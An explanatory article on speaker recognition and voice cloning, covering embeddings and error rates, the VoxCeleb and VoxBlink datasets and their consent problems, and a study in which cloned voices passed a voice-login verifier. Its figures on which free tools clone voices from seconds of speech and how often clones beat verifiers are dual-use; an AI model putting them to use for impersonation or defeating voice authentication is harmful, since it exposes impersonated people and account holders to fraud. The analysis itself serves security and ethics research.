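# Voice Matching and Voice Cloning: Identity, Consent and the Indexing of Public Figures' Voices

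## How software recognises a voice and how it copies one

Voice matching uses software to decide who is speaking on a recording. Its technical name is speaker recognition, as distinct from speech recognition, which turns spoken words into text. Voice cloning software generates new speech in a person's voice, often words the person never said. Matching is much older. Between 1996 and 1998 a small crossing on the US-Canada border used it to let local residents through at night, and in 2013 Barclays Wealth, a British private bank, began recognising telephone customers from about half a minute of ordinary conversation. Cloning from a few seconds of speech dates only from the late 2010s, and by 2026 free programs could do it from three seconds.

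Voice matching and voice cloning can both use an index of public figures' voices. Politicians, actors and broadcasters leave hours of speech online, and anyone who gathers that speech, attaches names to it and makes it searchable has built such an index. A newsroom could use it to check whether the voice in a leaked recording is really a minister's, and a forger could use it to fake the minister's voice. How much the newsroom's use helps the forger depends on how the software works.

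### From a recording to a decision

A matching system cuts a recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures how much energy each slice holds in several dozen frequency bands. A neural network called the encoder turns these measurements into a single list of numbers, usually a few hundred, which engineers call a speaker embedding. Companies and statutes tend to say "voiceprint", and courts decide what that word covers. The list has the same length whether the recording lasts two seconds or ten minutes, so recordings of different lengths can be compared. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) describes an encoder that researchers still use widely. It computes statistics over all the slices and gives some slices more weight than others.

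Developers train the encoder on many recordings labelled by speaker, adjusting it until embeddings of the same person's voice lie close together and embeddings of different people's voices lie far apart. They do not write rules for what makes a voice distinctive, and the training needs no transcripts.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings **a** and **b**:

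cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

Here ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means that the embeddings point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In an invented example with three numbers instead of hundreds, a minister's stored embedding is (2, 1, 2) and a new recording gives (2, 2, 1). Both have length 3. The top of the fraction is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so the score is 8/9, or 0.89. Another recording gives (−1, 2, 2), also of length 3. The top is then −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, so the score is 4/9, or 0.44. If the operator has set the threshold at 0.7, the system accepts the first recording as a match and rejects the second.

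Real thresholds vary by encoder because different encoders spread their scores differently. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a verifier in which two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8.

The system uses the same arithmetic for two tasks. Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be and takes a single comparison. Identification, or one-to-many matching, looks for the speaker in an index of people. The system compares the recording with every entry and returns the closest match, or nobody if no score reaches the threshold.

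### Thresholds and errors

A false acceptance is a match between two different speakers, and a false rejection is a failure to match two recordings of the same speaker. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of recordings by the same person and 1,000 pairs by different people. A threshold of 0.5 might wrongly accept 40 of the mismatched pairs and wrongly reject 5 of the genuine ones. At 0.7 the counts might be 2 and 60, and at 0.6 both might be 15. The equal error rate (EER) is the rate at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, here 1.5%. *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on shielding recordings from cloning, scores every pair, calculates both error rates at each possible threshold, and uses the threshold where they differ least.

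The EER is useful for comparing systems, but few operators would want to use the threshold that produces it. A bank would rather reject some genuine customers than accept an impostor, and Hong and colleagues accordingly tuned their verifier to accept one wrong speaker in 10,000. An archivist looking for every appearance of a dead actor would set the threshold low and remove the false matches by listening to them.

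Error rates on good audio are now very small. *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact encoder trained on about 8,675 hours of speech from 63,934 people. Using four seconds of each clip, the encoder reached an equal error rate (EER) of 0.35% on a standard test drawn from VoxCeleb, a public set of celebrity recordings. On 26 versions of the same audio degraded by compression, filtering and noise, the EER was 1.99%.

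Searching an index is harder than checking one claim, because every extra name is another chance of a wrong match. If a verifier accepts one wrong speaker in 10,000, a stranger's voice has about a 10% chance of at least one false match against an index of 1,000 people, and about 63% against 10,000, assuming the comparisons are independent. They are not quite independent, as Borodin and colleagues describe "hubs", embeddings that turn up near the top of many unrelated searches. In their search of a large collection of YouTube speech, about 74% of the top results belonged to the right speaker, rising to 77% after a step that penalised hubs and rewarded mutual neighbours.

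Voice actors are hard to tell apart because trained voices resemble one another and each actor performs in many styles. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) describes an index of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, built mostly from samples on their agencies' websites. The best combination of encoders still gave the wrong name for about 2.6% of clips, and the error stayed at 13% when the clips being compared came from different recording sessions. An index of public figures would include many actors and broadcasters, so these results are probably closer to its hard cases than those from the celebrity benchmark.

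All of these rates describe people speaking in their own voices. The American standards agency NIST states the same assumption in its digital authentication guidelines, which allow a biometric check to wrongly match at most one "zero-effort" impostor in 10,000, meaning someone who makes no attempt to imitate anybody. This limit does not apply to voice, because the guidelines forbid voice comparison outright.

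### From a sample to a clone

A cloning system takes two inputs, a short sample of the target's speech and the text to speak. It derives a description of the speaker from the sample. A synthesiser combines that description with the text to produce either a spectrogram (a table of energies by time and frequency) or a string of compact audio codes. A final component turns the spectrogram or codes into sound.

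*Cross-Lingual F5-TTS 2* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts recent systems into three families. Some generate audio codes one after another, much as a language model generates words. Others produce all the slices of a spectrogram in parallel, and hybrids generate a rough version step by step, then refine it. Most systems in all three families also need a transcript of the sample. This is inconvenient when the sample is in a language the user doesn't know, and Liu and colleagues retrained one system to work without a transcript.

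The amount of speech needed to clone a voice depends on whether the developer changes the model. *Voice cloning*, a guide from ElevenLabs, one of the large commercial providers, describes two methods. In instant cloning, the sample guides the model's output without changing its parameters. In professional cloning, the company fine-tunes the model, adjusting its parameters to fit one person. An instant clone made from calm narration may sound different when the text calls for strong emotion, and a fine-tuned clone works better. ElevenLabs has a commercial interest in saying so because it reserves fine-tuning for its more expensive plans, but more speech does give a model more examples of how a person talks.

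Qwen3-TTS, a family of models that anyone can download, needs only three seconds of recorded speech to copy a voice, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026).

| System | Speech needed from the target | Retraining for each voice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 3 seconds | None | *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* |
| ElevenLabs, instant | 10 seconds at least, 1–2 minutes recommended | None | ElevenLabs |
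| GPT-SoVITS | 30 seconds to 2 minutes | About 10 minutes | Hong and colleagues |
| Bert-VITS2 | 1–5 minutes | About 2 hours | Hong and colleagues |
| RVC | 10–30 minutes | About 2 hours | Hong and colleagues |
| ElevenLabs, professional | 30–180 minutes | Yes | ElevenLabs |

Three seconds of speech is a minimum for cloning a voice, and slightly longer clips work better. Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, cut clips from YouTube recordings, cloned the voice from each clip, and measured the cosine similarity between the clone and other speech by the same person. For Qwen3-TTS, the average was 0.556 with three-second clips, 0.604 with five seconds and 0.650 with ten. Failures, where the output garbled at least half the words or ran on without stopping, fell from 3.05% to 1.64%. Choosing a good three-second clip instead of a random one also cut word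 errors by about a third.

The computer scientist Siwei Lyu (2025), in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, holds that voice cloning has crossed an "indistinguishable threshold" and that a few seconds of audio are enough to make a convincing clone. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check. Three listeners heard a real recording from a meeting and a clone speaking the same words, then picked the one they thought was real. A perfect clone would be picked half the time. Qwen3-TTS's clone was picked in 27% or 35.6% of rounds, depending on how the system took in the voice sample, and none of its three rivals exceeded 9%. Listeners could usually still tell the two apart side by side, but some of the clues they reported, such as background voices and microphone noise that the clones lacked, have little to do with the voice itself. Lyu's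 claim seems more reasonable for phone calls, where the listener has no genuine recording to compare, than for this test.

### The encoder that does both jobs

A cloning system needs a description of the speaker very close to the one a matching system already computes. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed that one network could provide the description for both. At Google, they trained an encoder purely for verification, on 36 million utterances from 18,000 users of a voice search service. They then froze it and trained a synthesiser on a separate group of about 1,200 audiobook readers. At every step of generation, the synthesiser received the encoder's 256-number embedding of the voice to produce. Given a few seconds of speech from someone in neither group, the system spoke new sentences in roughly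 that person's voice.

A better recogniser produces better copies. When the encoder was trained on 1,200 speakers, listeners rated the clones' likeness to the target at 2.23 out of 5, and with 18,000 speakers the rating rose to 3.03. The encoders trained on the fewest speakers were also smaller networks, so the number of speakers may not explain the whole gain. Jia and colleagues also fed the synthesiser random points from the embedding space, each a list of 256 numbers with no recording behind it, and got natural speech in voices that belonged to no real person.

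The clones' likeness score rose from 2.85 with one second of sample speech to 3.31 with three seconds, then stopped improving. The team attributed this to how little information such a small embedding can hold. Clones typically scored above 0.6 when compared with the real speaker but above 0.7 when compared with other clones of that speaker, and a verifier could still tell real speech from synthetic speech. The paper concluded that the clones did not resemble their targets closely enough to pass for them, but it also warned that people could use such a system to impersonate others without consent.

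Many current systems get round the ceiling by taking the sample directly as a prompt. The synthesiser receives the audio itself, in coded form, and carries on as if the same person had kept talking. F5-TTS works this way. Qwen3-TTS offers a choice between a prompt with its transcript and a speaker embedding alone. Several systems use both at once:

- CosyVoice 3, as *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes it, combines audio codes and a spectrogram from the sample with a speaker embedding.
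- *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) uses an embedding when it plans the speech, and an embedding plus the sample's spectrogram when it renders the sound.
- *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) does much the same for a model that generates video with sound.

Liu and colleagues write that an embedding keeps only a coarse identity and loses local timbre and rhythm, and the Qwen team likewise recommends the prompt for rhythm and intonation. When Baroudi and colleagues compared the two modes of Qwen3-TTS, the prompt copied timbre better from clean recordings (80.2 against 61.5 on their 100-point scale), but the embedding came closer to the real speaker's timing on all four kinds of speech they tested. This may be because the sample and the target text came from different sentences, and a prompt carries over the sample's rhythm, which may not suit the target.

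Some modern cloning systems still use encoders designed for matching. *VoxMorph* (Krishnamurthy and Rattani, 2026) steers a modern synthesiser with two of them, one trained with the scheme Jia and colleagues used. Other developers, such as the Qwen team, train an encoder together with the synthesiser, and its embeddings would not be interchangeable with those in a matching index. An attacker could therefore use recordings from a leaked index with any cloning system, but could use embeddings only with a synthesiser built around the same encoder. However, the 2018 experiment shows how an attacker could build such a synthesiser, and developers publish many matching encoders for anyone to download.

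Developers also use voice-matching software to measure how closely a clone resembles the original voice. Turetzky and Adi scored their clones with a verification encoder, and the video model's developers used three such encoders. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version is therefore picking the one most likely to pass a voice check.

### How matching and cloning feed each other

Put together, these facts make an argument about indexes of voices:

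1. Matching software can pick out one person's speech from a mass of unlabelled audio.
2. Speech that reliably belongs to one known person is the raw material for a clone.
3. Matching software accepts many clones as the person.
4. So the better people get at recognising voices, the easier it becomes to gather material for copying them, and the less a recognised voice proves.

There is good evidence that matching can find the speech, because researchers already use similar methods. Turetzky and Adi started from YouTube videos that often had several people talking, and used speaker embeddings to keep only the main speaker's words. According to Liu and colleagues, the makers of some commercial-scale cloning systems collect training speech from open recordings with speaker diarization, which splits a recording by who is talking when. Neither method required the speakers' names, but a name could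 be added by comparing the voice with an index of named voices.

Labelled voice collections have been used for cloning. *Text-To-Speech Synthesis In The Wild* (2024) turned VoxCeleb1, which has 1,251 speakers, into training data for synthesisers, partly because a set made for speaker recognition has only one person in each clip. *SpoofCeleb* (2024) then trained 23 speech synthesisers on the result. Both projects were meant to help build detectors of fake speech, but the recordings would have been equally useful to a forger.

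A clone can pass as the person because the cosine formula does not depend on whether a person or a program made the sound. If a clone of the invented minister gives the embedding (1, 2, 2), it scores 8/9, the same as the genuine recording. Hong and colleagues found that clones from three open-source systems often got past their verifier, though at very different rates. But cloning also shifts the embedding. When Kato cloned indexed voice actors with one program and scored the clones with a general-purpose English encoder, 32% fell below the threshold. At the same threshold, the encoder wrongly matched roughly half the clones of people who were not in the index to an actor who was. An encoder trained on Japanese voice actors reduced those wrongful matches to between 1.5% and 10%.

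A forger can find a president's voice without matching software, because broadcasters put the name in the title of the video, and three seconds of speech is enough to clone the voice. An index of very famous voices therefore gives a forger little beyond the convenience of cleaner clips, more of them, and the guest's words already separated from the host's. It gives much more when it includes people who speak in public without being well known, such as a junior official in the recording of a committee hearing, whose words online have no name attached until software identifies the speaker. An index probably adds more danger the less famous the people in it are.

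### Three separate consents

Someone who speaks into a microphone has agreed, at most, to be recorded. Whether software may identify them from the recording and whether it may speak in their voice are separate questions.

The research above shows how easily a recording made for one purpose can be used for another. The people whose speech trained Jia and colleagues' encoder were talking to a search service. Their recordings, with identities anonymised, trained a network to tell speakers apart, and that network then guided a system that imitates other people's voices. Kato's voice actors had samples on their agencies' websites for prospective clients. Kato matched those samples and cloned some of the voices to study how to protect them. Turetzky and Adi chose YouTube videos under a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse, but the uploader grants that licence, and a guest on someone else's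 programme may never have heard of it.

Some cloning services try to check whether users are copying someone else's voice. ElevenLabs has users pass a live voice check meant to confirm that they are the person in the samples, but acknowledges that the check cannot guarantee this.

A person who agrees to one use of their voice may accept or refuse the others. A bank's customer may accept matching at every call and never want a clone to exist. An audiobook narrator may sell the right to a clone and still object to a company that tracks their voice across the internet. A performer who wants a cloning service to refuse their voice has to let the service match it, because the service cannot otherwise recognise the voice when somebody uploads it.

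## VoxCeleb: celebrity voices collected to train matching systems

Three researchers at the University of Oxford assembled VoxCeleb from YouTube videos in 2017 to give voice-matching software realistic training data. The people in the videos had agreed to talk on camera, usually in an interview, but nobody asked them about voice matching or cloning. The collection soon became the field's standard material for training and testing. Because every clip is labeled with a celebrity's name, it can also serve as an index of celebrities' voices.

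### How the Oxford group built it

Earlier collections mostly held telephone calls or speech from laboratories. The one free collection drawn from ordinary media, Speakers in the Wild, had only 299 people because humans had to label its clips. Nagrani, Chung and Zisserman (2017), in *VoxCeleb*, replaced the human labeller with face recognition. If software can tell that a face on screen is a certain actor's, and that this face is the one talking, then the sound belongs to that actor. Their program worked in five steps:

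1. It started from 2,622 names in VGG Face, an existing collection of celebrity photographs. The names came from the most-searched people in Freebase, a general database of facts, who also appeared in the film database IMDb.
2. It searched YouTube for each name plus the word "interview" and downloaded the top 50 videos.
3. It found the faces in every frame and joined up the appearances of one face within a camera shot.
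4. A network named SyncNet compared each face's mouth movements with the soundtrack. The program dropped faces that did not fit the sound, which also got rid of dubbing and voice-over.
5. A face-recognition network trained on the VGG Face photographs checked whether the talking face was the named celebrity. If so, the program kept that stretch of audio as a clip.

The group set both checks very strictly. On separate benchmarks, at the same settings, neither check produced a false positive, but the speaking check missed 39% of the true cases and the face check missed 27%. The group could accept missing so many because YouTube had plenty of video. The final collection contained 153,516 clips of 1,251 people, with an average length of 8.2 seconds and at least 45 clips per person.

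A year later, for *VoxCeleb2*, Chung, Nagrani and Zisserman (2018) started from more than 9,000 names, took 100 videos for each and used software that could recognise faces in profile. They collected 1,128,246 clips of 6,112 people, of whom 29% were American, down from 64% in the first collection. They also used voice matching to remove duplicates, since people often upload the same video twice. An encoder from the first project compared each person's clips with one another, and the program deleted one of any pair that came out nearly identical.

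The accuracy of the voice labels therefore depends on the face recognition used to produce them. Leschanowsky, Rusti and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Perspective on Ethical Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research*, point out that any bias in that software carries over into the voice data. They add that actors and singers control their voices and accents unusually well, so they are not representative of ordinary speakers.

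### What the group released, and on what terms

Oxford published the YouTube addresses, timestamps, face detections, and cropped audio and video. The licence text, Oxford VGG's *VoxCeleb Dataset*, puts the data under Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which lets anyone reuse material, even commercially, if they credit the source. The text leaves the copyright with the owners of the videos, so Oxford licensed clips it did not own. Creative Commons licences cover copyright, not a person's privacy or publicity rights, and the Oxford text doesn't mention the speakers' rights.

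None of the five collection steps involved contacting a speaker. According to Leschanowsky and colleagues, the creators did not obtain consent, and at first justified this by saying the videos were on the public internet. Oxford later replaced the download link on its site with a privacy notice, which relies on an exemption for scientific research in British data protection law. Leschanowsky and colleagues doubt that the exemption should cover voice data collected for speaker recognition, because armies, police and the surveillance industry use that technology widely.

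The data is still easy to find. KAIST, a South Korean university, has a *VoxCeleb* page that offers the addresses and timestamps to anyone and the audio and video on request. The page describes the data as available "for research purposes", a limit that the Creative Commons licence does not contain, and it doesn't explain how speakers can have their clips removed. OpenSLR, a public archive of speech resources, has a page called *VoxCeleb Data* with files listing each speaker's identity. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada keeps a copy for researchers who confirm that they have registered with the owners.

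Deleting every copy of VoxCeleb would not undo the training of models that have already used it. Praat, a program that phoneticians use to analyse speech, includes an encoder trained on VoxCeleb2, according to its *VoxCeleb CC-BY-4.0 license* page.

Within a few months, other researchers had turned the training data into a search tool. *Who Do I Sound Like?* (2018) describes a website that compares a visitor's voice with those of the roughly 7,000 people in the two collections and returns the closest-sounding celebrities on YouTube. The published names, video addresses and timings were enough to build it. The site was meant as an entertaining demonstration, but it would work just as well on a recording of someone other than the visitor.

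### From celebrities to anyone with a profile photo

VoxCeleb relied on a collection of photographs of famous people, which *VoxBlink* (2023) and its successor replaced with photographs that people upload themselves. For *VoxBlink2* (2024), Lin, Cheng and colleagues searched YouTube with keywords in 18 languages and gathered over 6 million one-minute videos from users whose profile picture was a photo of themselves. Software compared the faces in each user's videos with the profile picture and kept the speech of the matching face. VoxBlink2 covers 111,284 users, whose videos span 786 days on average. When the team checked 50 speakers by hand, the labels were 92% accurate, up from 72% for the first VoxBlink.

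VoxBlink2 labels each speaker with a YouTube account, which may or may not carry a real name. *VieSpeaker* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gets names without using images. Its software splits a Vietnamese recording by speaker, then passes samples of each speaker's transcript to a large language model, along with the video's title, channel name and description. The researchers instruct the model to give a name only on explicit evidence, such as a guest introducing herself or the host addressing her, and otherwise to answer "Unknown". The method therefore works on radio interviews, phone-in programmes and podcasts, where there is no face to recognise. Pham and colleagues present the wider reach "beyond public figures" as an advantage, which it is for training.

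The largest collection by number of people, *TidyVoice* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026), draws instead on Common Voice, a Mozilla project in which volunteers record themselves reading sentences aloud. The recordings have contributor numbers rather than names, and sometimes several people share a number, so the team ran a voice matcher over the files under each number and removed those that scored too low.

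| Collection | Year | People | Hours | Who they are | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1 | 2017 | 1,251 | 352 | Celebrities | Face matched to named photographs |
| VoxCeleb2 | 2018 | 6,112 | 2,442 | Celebrities | Face matched to named photographs |
| VoxBlink | 2023 | 38,065 | 2,135 | YouTube users | Face matched to profile photo |
| VoxBlink2 | 2024 | 111,284 | 16,672 | YouTube users | Face matched to profile photo |
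| VieSpeaker | 2026 | 4,715 | 902 | People on Vietnamese shows and podcasts | Language model reading titles and transcripts |
| TidyVoice, one-language speakers | 2026 | 212,617 | 8,138 | Volunteers reading aloud | Contributor number, checked by voice |

### Error rates on celebrities and on everyone else

The original VoxCeleb test uses pairs of clips from 40 people whose names begin with E, whom the group kept out of training. The best equal error rate was 7.8% in 2017 and 3.95% a year later. Lin and colleagues reached 0.17% in 2024, and *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning* (2025) reports 0.12%, or about 45 mistakes on the current list of 37,611 pairs.

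The original VoxCeleb1 test uses only 40 people, mostly American men, which is a narrow basis for judging a technology. Leschanowsky and colleagues reviewed 673 papers from Interspeech, one of the two main speech research conferences, and found that over half of all evaluations in 2020 and 2021 used VoxCeleb1. The full dataset allows harder tests, such as VoxCeleb1-H, which only pairs people of the same nationality and gender. The encoder of Borodin and colleagues has an error rate of 1.06% on that test, three times its rate on the original.

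Error rates are much higher outside celebrity interviews. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 public encoders on 9.15 million pairs of recordings in 11 kinds of situation, including distant microphones, whispering, overlapping talk and recordings made years apart. The best encoder, built on the same pretrained speech model as the 0.12% system, had an average error rate of 9.96%. Among the five best, the rate was around 26–27% when a person's two recordings came from different kinds of programme, and 20–22% on the tests of accent and dialect. Short clips also raised the error rate. On VoxCeleb speech, the average across all 18 encoders was 31.2% for half-second clips and 4.7% for three-second ones. The encoders were used as released, without being adapted to the new conditions, so a careful operator could probably do somewhat better. Still, comparing a minister's speech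 in parliament with a leaked phone call looks more like these tests than like the celebrity one.

### Searching for someone who may not be in the index

In open-set identification, the person on the recording may not be in the index. Most real searches are open-set because no index includes everyone.

Lin and colleagues built a test of it from the first VoxBlink. They measured how many indexed speakers the system named correctly while limiting false alarms to a fixed share of strangers. With five clips on file for each person and a 0.1% limit on false alarms, the system named 97% of the known speakers in an index of 60 people, 92% with 600 people and only 25% with 6,000. With a 1% limit, it named 87% with 6,000 people, or 66% if the index held a single clip of each. Their encoder had an error rate of 1.02% on the celebrity test, so today's best encoders would presumably do better. Some of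 the drop at 0.1% may come from labelling mistakes, because a person with two YouTube accounts could be counted as a stranger under one and match his own voice under the other.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the decline. Suppose that each comparison with a wrong person has a probability *f* of producing a false match. A search of *N* entries for somebody who isn't there then produces *N* × *f* false matches on average. At *f* = 0.01%, or one in 10,000, an index of 100,000 voices gives 10 of them. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

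1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

To keep that chance at 1%, *f* has to be about 0.01/*N*. For 100,000 voices this means one in ten million, a thousand times stricter than the one in 10,000 that engineers often aim for in verification. Here is what would happen if someone used the collections above as indexes:

| Index | Average false matches at *f* = 0.01% | Chance of at least one | *f* needed to keep that chance at 1% |
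|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1 (1,251) | 0.13 | 12% | 1 in 124,000 |
| VoxCeleb2 (6,112) | 0.61 | 46% | 1 in 608,000 |
| VoxBlink2 (111,284) | 11 | over 99.99% | 1 in 11 million |
| TidyVoice (212,617) | 21 | over 99.99% | 1 in 21 million |

It would be hard even to confirm that an encoder had reached a false-match rate of one in ten million. Shangguan and colleagues' whole benchmark has about 8 million pairs of different speakers, so an encoder with that rate should make less than one mistake on it, on average. VoxBlink2 could supply about 6 billion pairs, but its labels are only 92% accurate, so labelling errors would far outnumber the errors being measured.

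*VoxWatch* (Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero, 2023), a study from Amazon's cloud division, provides a check on the independence assumption. It used VoxCeleb to build watchlists of different sizes, like those a bank might keep of known fraudsters, and set the threshold so that the system missed 5% of the people on the list. With the weakest encoder, strangers set off a false alarm 2.4% of the time with 50 people on the list and 16.1% of the time with 500. Starting from 2.4%, the formula predicts 21.6% for 500 people, so it somewhat overestimates the chance of any false match but gets the scale right.

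The likely reason is that false matches cluster. Heo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, note that a stranger usually scores high because the recording shares a channel or setting with the indexed speech, which raises the score against many people at once. The average is still *N* × *f* false matches per search, but they are concentrated in fewer searches.

Heo and colleagues used this pattern in a method that lowers the score of the best match when the clip also resembles many other people in the index, and again when its pattern of resemblances differs from that of the named person's own recordings. With 150 audiobook readers in the index and false alarms held to 0.5%, the share of speech segments given the right name rose from 82% to 87%. With 53 people from real Korean meetings, it rose from 80% to 82%. They also tried a standard correction that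 adjusts each score by comparison with the other voices in the index. On the meetings, it cut accuracy at 1% false alarms from 82% to 42%, because the encoder produced similar results for people enrolled from the same meeting. An index of public figures would probably have the same problem, since guests on one programme share a studio and a microphone.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) reviews evidence from face recognition that a larger gallery is more likely to contain a strong lookalike, so wrong matches become more convincing as well as more frequent. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) links false arrests to searches where the wanted person was not in the gallery and the software's top suggestion was someone else. Searching a voice index could lead to the same mistake, and an investigator may find a similar voice harder to rule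 out than a similar face.

### Is a public recording permission enough?

The best argument for VoxCeleb is the research done with it. Before 2017, the main collections of telephone speech cost money. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes them, charges $3,850 for a university's annual subscription and $27,500 for a company's. VoxCeleb was free, so anyone could take part, and error rates on the shared test fell by a factor of 65 in eight years. Some of this work protects speakers. Researchers use VoxCeleb to train and test systems that disguise voices while keeping the words intelligible, and organisers of contests to detect fake speech use it too. Peri and colleagues mention searching audio archives and stopping repeat fraudsters as further uses of voice matching.

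The case against collecting these voices is that a celebrity who gives an interview agrees to be watched, quoted and recognised by people who know the voice. That agreement does not cover a stranger using an unlabelled recording to identify the speaker in a second. Leschanowsky and colleagues also ask whether scraping voices, now that they can be cloned, violates people's security as well as their privacy, as publishing their credit card details would. The comparison fits the ordinary YouTube users in VoxBlink2 better than it fits film stars.

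Consent at the time of recording does not resolve every ethical concern either. The volunteers in the older telephone collections were paid, and an ethics board reviewed the project. But Leschanowsky and colleagues observe that those people agreed before anyone could clone a voice from a phone call, and might refuse now.

Farhadipour and colleagues provide some evidence on whether volunteers' recordings could replace scraped speech. A ResNet-34 trained only on their volunteers' reading had an error rate of 11.14% on the original VoxCeleb test, against 0.39% for the same network trained on the scraped VoxBlink2 and VoxCeleb2 datasets. On unscripted online conversations the gap was smaller, 4.86% against 2.81%, and a network trained on the scraped speech and then on the volunteers' did best, at 2.00%. Scraped speech still improves accuracy, mainly because people reading aloud sound different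 from people talking. Recording volunteers in conversation might close much of the gap, but it would cost money.

Training does not require names, because a contributor number is enough to show which clips belong to the same person. A newsroom checking a suspicious recording of a minister does not need a large index of names either, because it only has to compare the recording with one person's voice. An archivist looking for a dead actor compares one voice with many tapes. False matches increase with the number of tapes, but the archivist can check them by listening. Only identifying an unknown voice depends on a large named index, and that use has the highest error rates and puts the speaker at the greatest risk.

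Oxford could have published VoxCeleb with numbers in place of names, but this would have protected the speakers only a little, since the YouTube addresses lead to interviews with the speakers' names in the titles. Releasing the audio without the addresses would have been safer, but anyone with another recording of a celebrity could still have found that person's clips by matching the voice.

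## A voice login tested against cloned speakers

Banks and government agencies use one-to-one voice matching to check who is calling them. The Irish bank AIB explains its version to customers in *What is Voice ID?* This kind of login avoids the false matches that come with searching a large index, but the caller may be using a clone of the customer's voice.

Hong and colleagues, two of whom work at the Chinese online bank WeBank, measured how often cloned voices get past this kind of check. They also tested a detector, a second program that classifies speech as human or synthetic regardless of who is speaking.

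### Clones against the verifier

The team picked 50 speakers, half of them women, from AISHELL-3, a public collection of Mandarin speech. They used 20 minutes of each person's speech to train three free cloning programs. GPT-SoVITS and Bert-VITS2 turn text into speech, while RVC changes a recording of one person so that it sounds like another. Each program then produced 20 minutes of fake speech for every speaker.

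The verifier was an ECAPA-TDNN encoder trained on VoxCeleb's celebrity interviews. Clones did thousands of times better than ordinary wrong speakers, of whom its threshold let through only one in 10,000:

| Cloning program | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

NIST advises that a biometric login should accept fewer than 7% of impostors who present a fake. Even the least successful program had a success rate six times that limit.

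Hong and colleagues did not publish the threshold, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Slightly fewer than half of RVC's clones passed and slightly more than half of GPT-SoVITS's did, so the threshold probably lies between the two programs' average scores. If each program's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread, the threshold would be about 0.58 and the standard deviation about 0.12. With those values, about 80% of Bert-VITS2's clones would pass, which is close to the actual figure.

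A stricter threshold would not help the bank much. By the same estimate, Bert-VITS2's clones would still pass about 43% of the time at a threshold of 0.7. That threshold is also in the middle of the usual range for genuine recordings, so the bank would turn away perhaps half of its real customers.

### What the verifier test leaves open

The paper's abstract says that clones can easily bypass "commercial speaker verification systems", but the team tested only one research model, which they had trained themselves. A bank's system could be better, because the bank can train it on phone calls in its customers' own language, or worse, if the bank bought it years ago.

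The abstract also describes the cloning programs as trained on very small samples, but each program received 20 minutes of speech, far more than GPT-SoVITS needs. Most bank customers don't have that much clear speech online, while politicians, broadcasters and podcasters do, so the acceptance rates probably apply better to public figures than to the average account holder.

Other details could push the rates either way:

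- The team appears to have set the threshold on a group of ten speakers. Ten people make only 45 pairs of different voices, which is a thin basis for a rate of one in 10,000.
- Nobody outside the team knows how often the verifier rejected genuine speakers, because the paper doesn't report it. NIST advises keeping that rate below 5%.
- The clones and the genuine speech came from the same collection, so they probably shared a recording style. That would raise the clones' scores. A real call also passes through a phone line, and these recordings did not.

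The rates also count attempts, not people. If every attempt with an RVC clone had the same independent chance of passing, a caller with three tries would have an 82% chance of getting in. But if some people's clones nearly always passed and others' nearly always failed, extra tries would make little difference. The paper gives no results for individual speakers.

### The detector on familiar and unfamiliar fakes

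The best detector in the study combines XLS-R, a speech model trained on 436,000 hours of audio in many languages, with AASIST, a network that detects traces of synthesis. The team trained the detector on real and cloned speech from 30 of the 50 speakers and tested it on ten others. The detector's equal error rate (EER) was 0.83%, against 12.43% for an older statistical method.

The detector had been trained on clips from the same three cloning programs used in the test, though not on the ten test speakers. For a harder test, the team gathered 326 clips, 157 of them real and 169 from eight synthesisers not used in training. The EER rose to 24.84%, meaning the detector missed about 42 of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 39 of the real clips.

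Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to the detector having learned the traces that the three programs used to train it leave in the sound. Newer synthesisers, especially diffusion models, which build speech by removing noise step by step, leave different traces and imitate breathing and rhythm more naturally. Hong and colleagues also argue that developers release new synthesisers every month, while retraining a detector takes months or years.

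The explanation is plausible, but the test behind it is small. With 169 fakes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 18% to 31%. The eight synthesisers supplied an average of about 21 clips each, and the paper does not break down the results by synthesiser. Most of the eight were closed systems or existed only as demonstrations, and developers tend to choose their best clips for a demonstration. Some are not really cloning tools. BinauralGrad produces spatial sound for two ears, and the PromptTTS programs create a voice from a written description. So the detector can fail badly on unfamiliar speech, but 24.84% may not be the rate for the programs fraudsters use.

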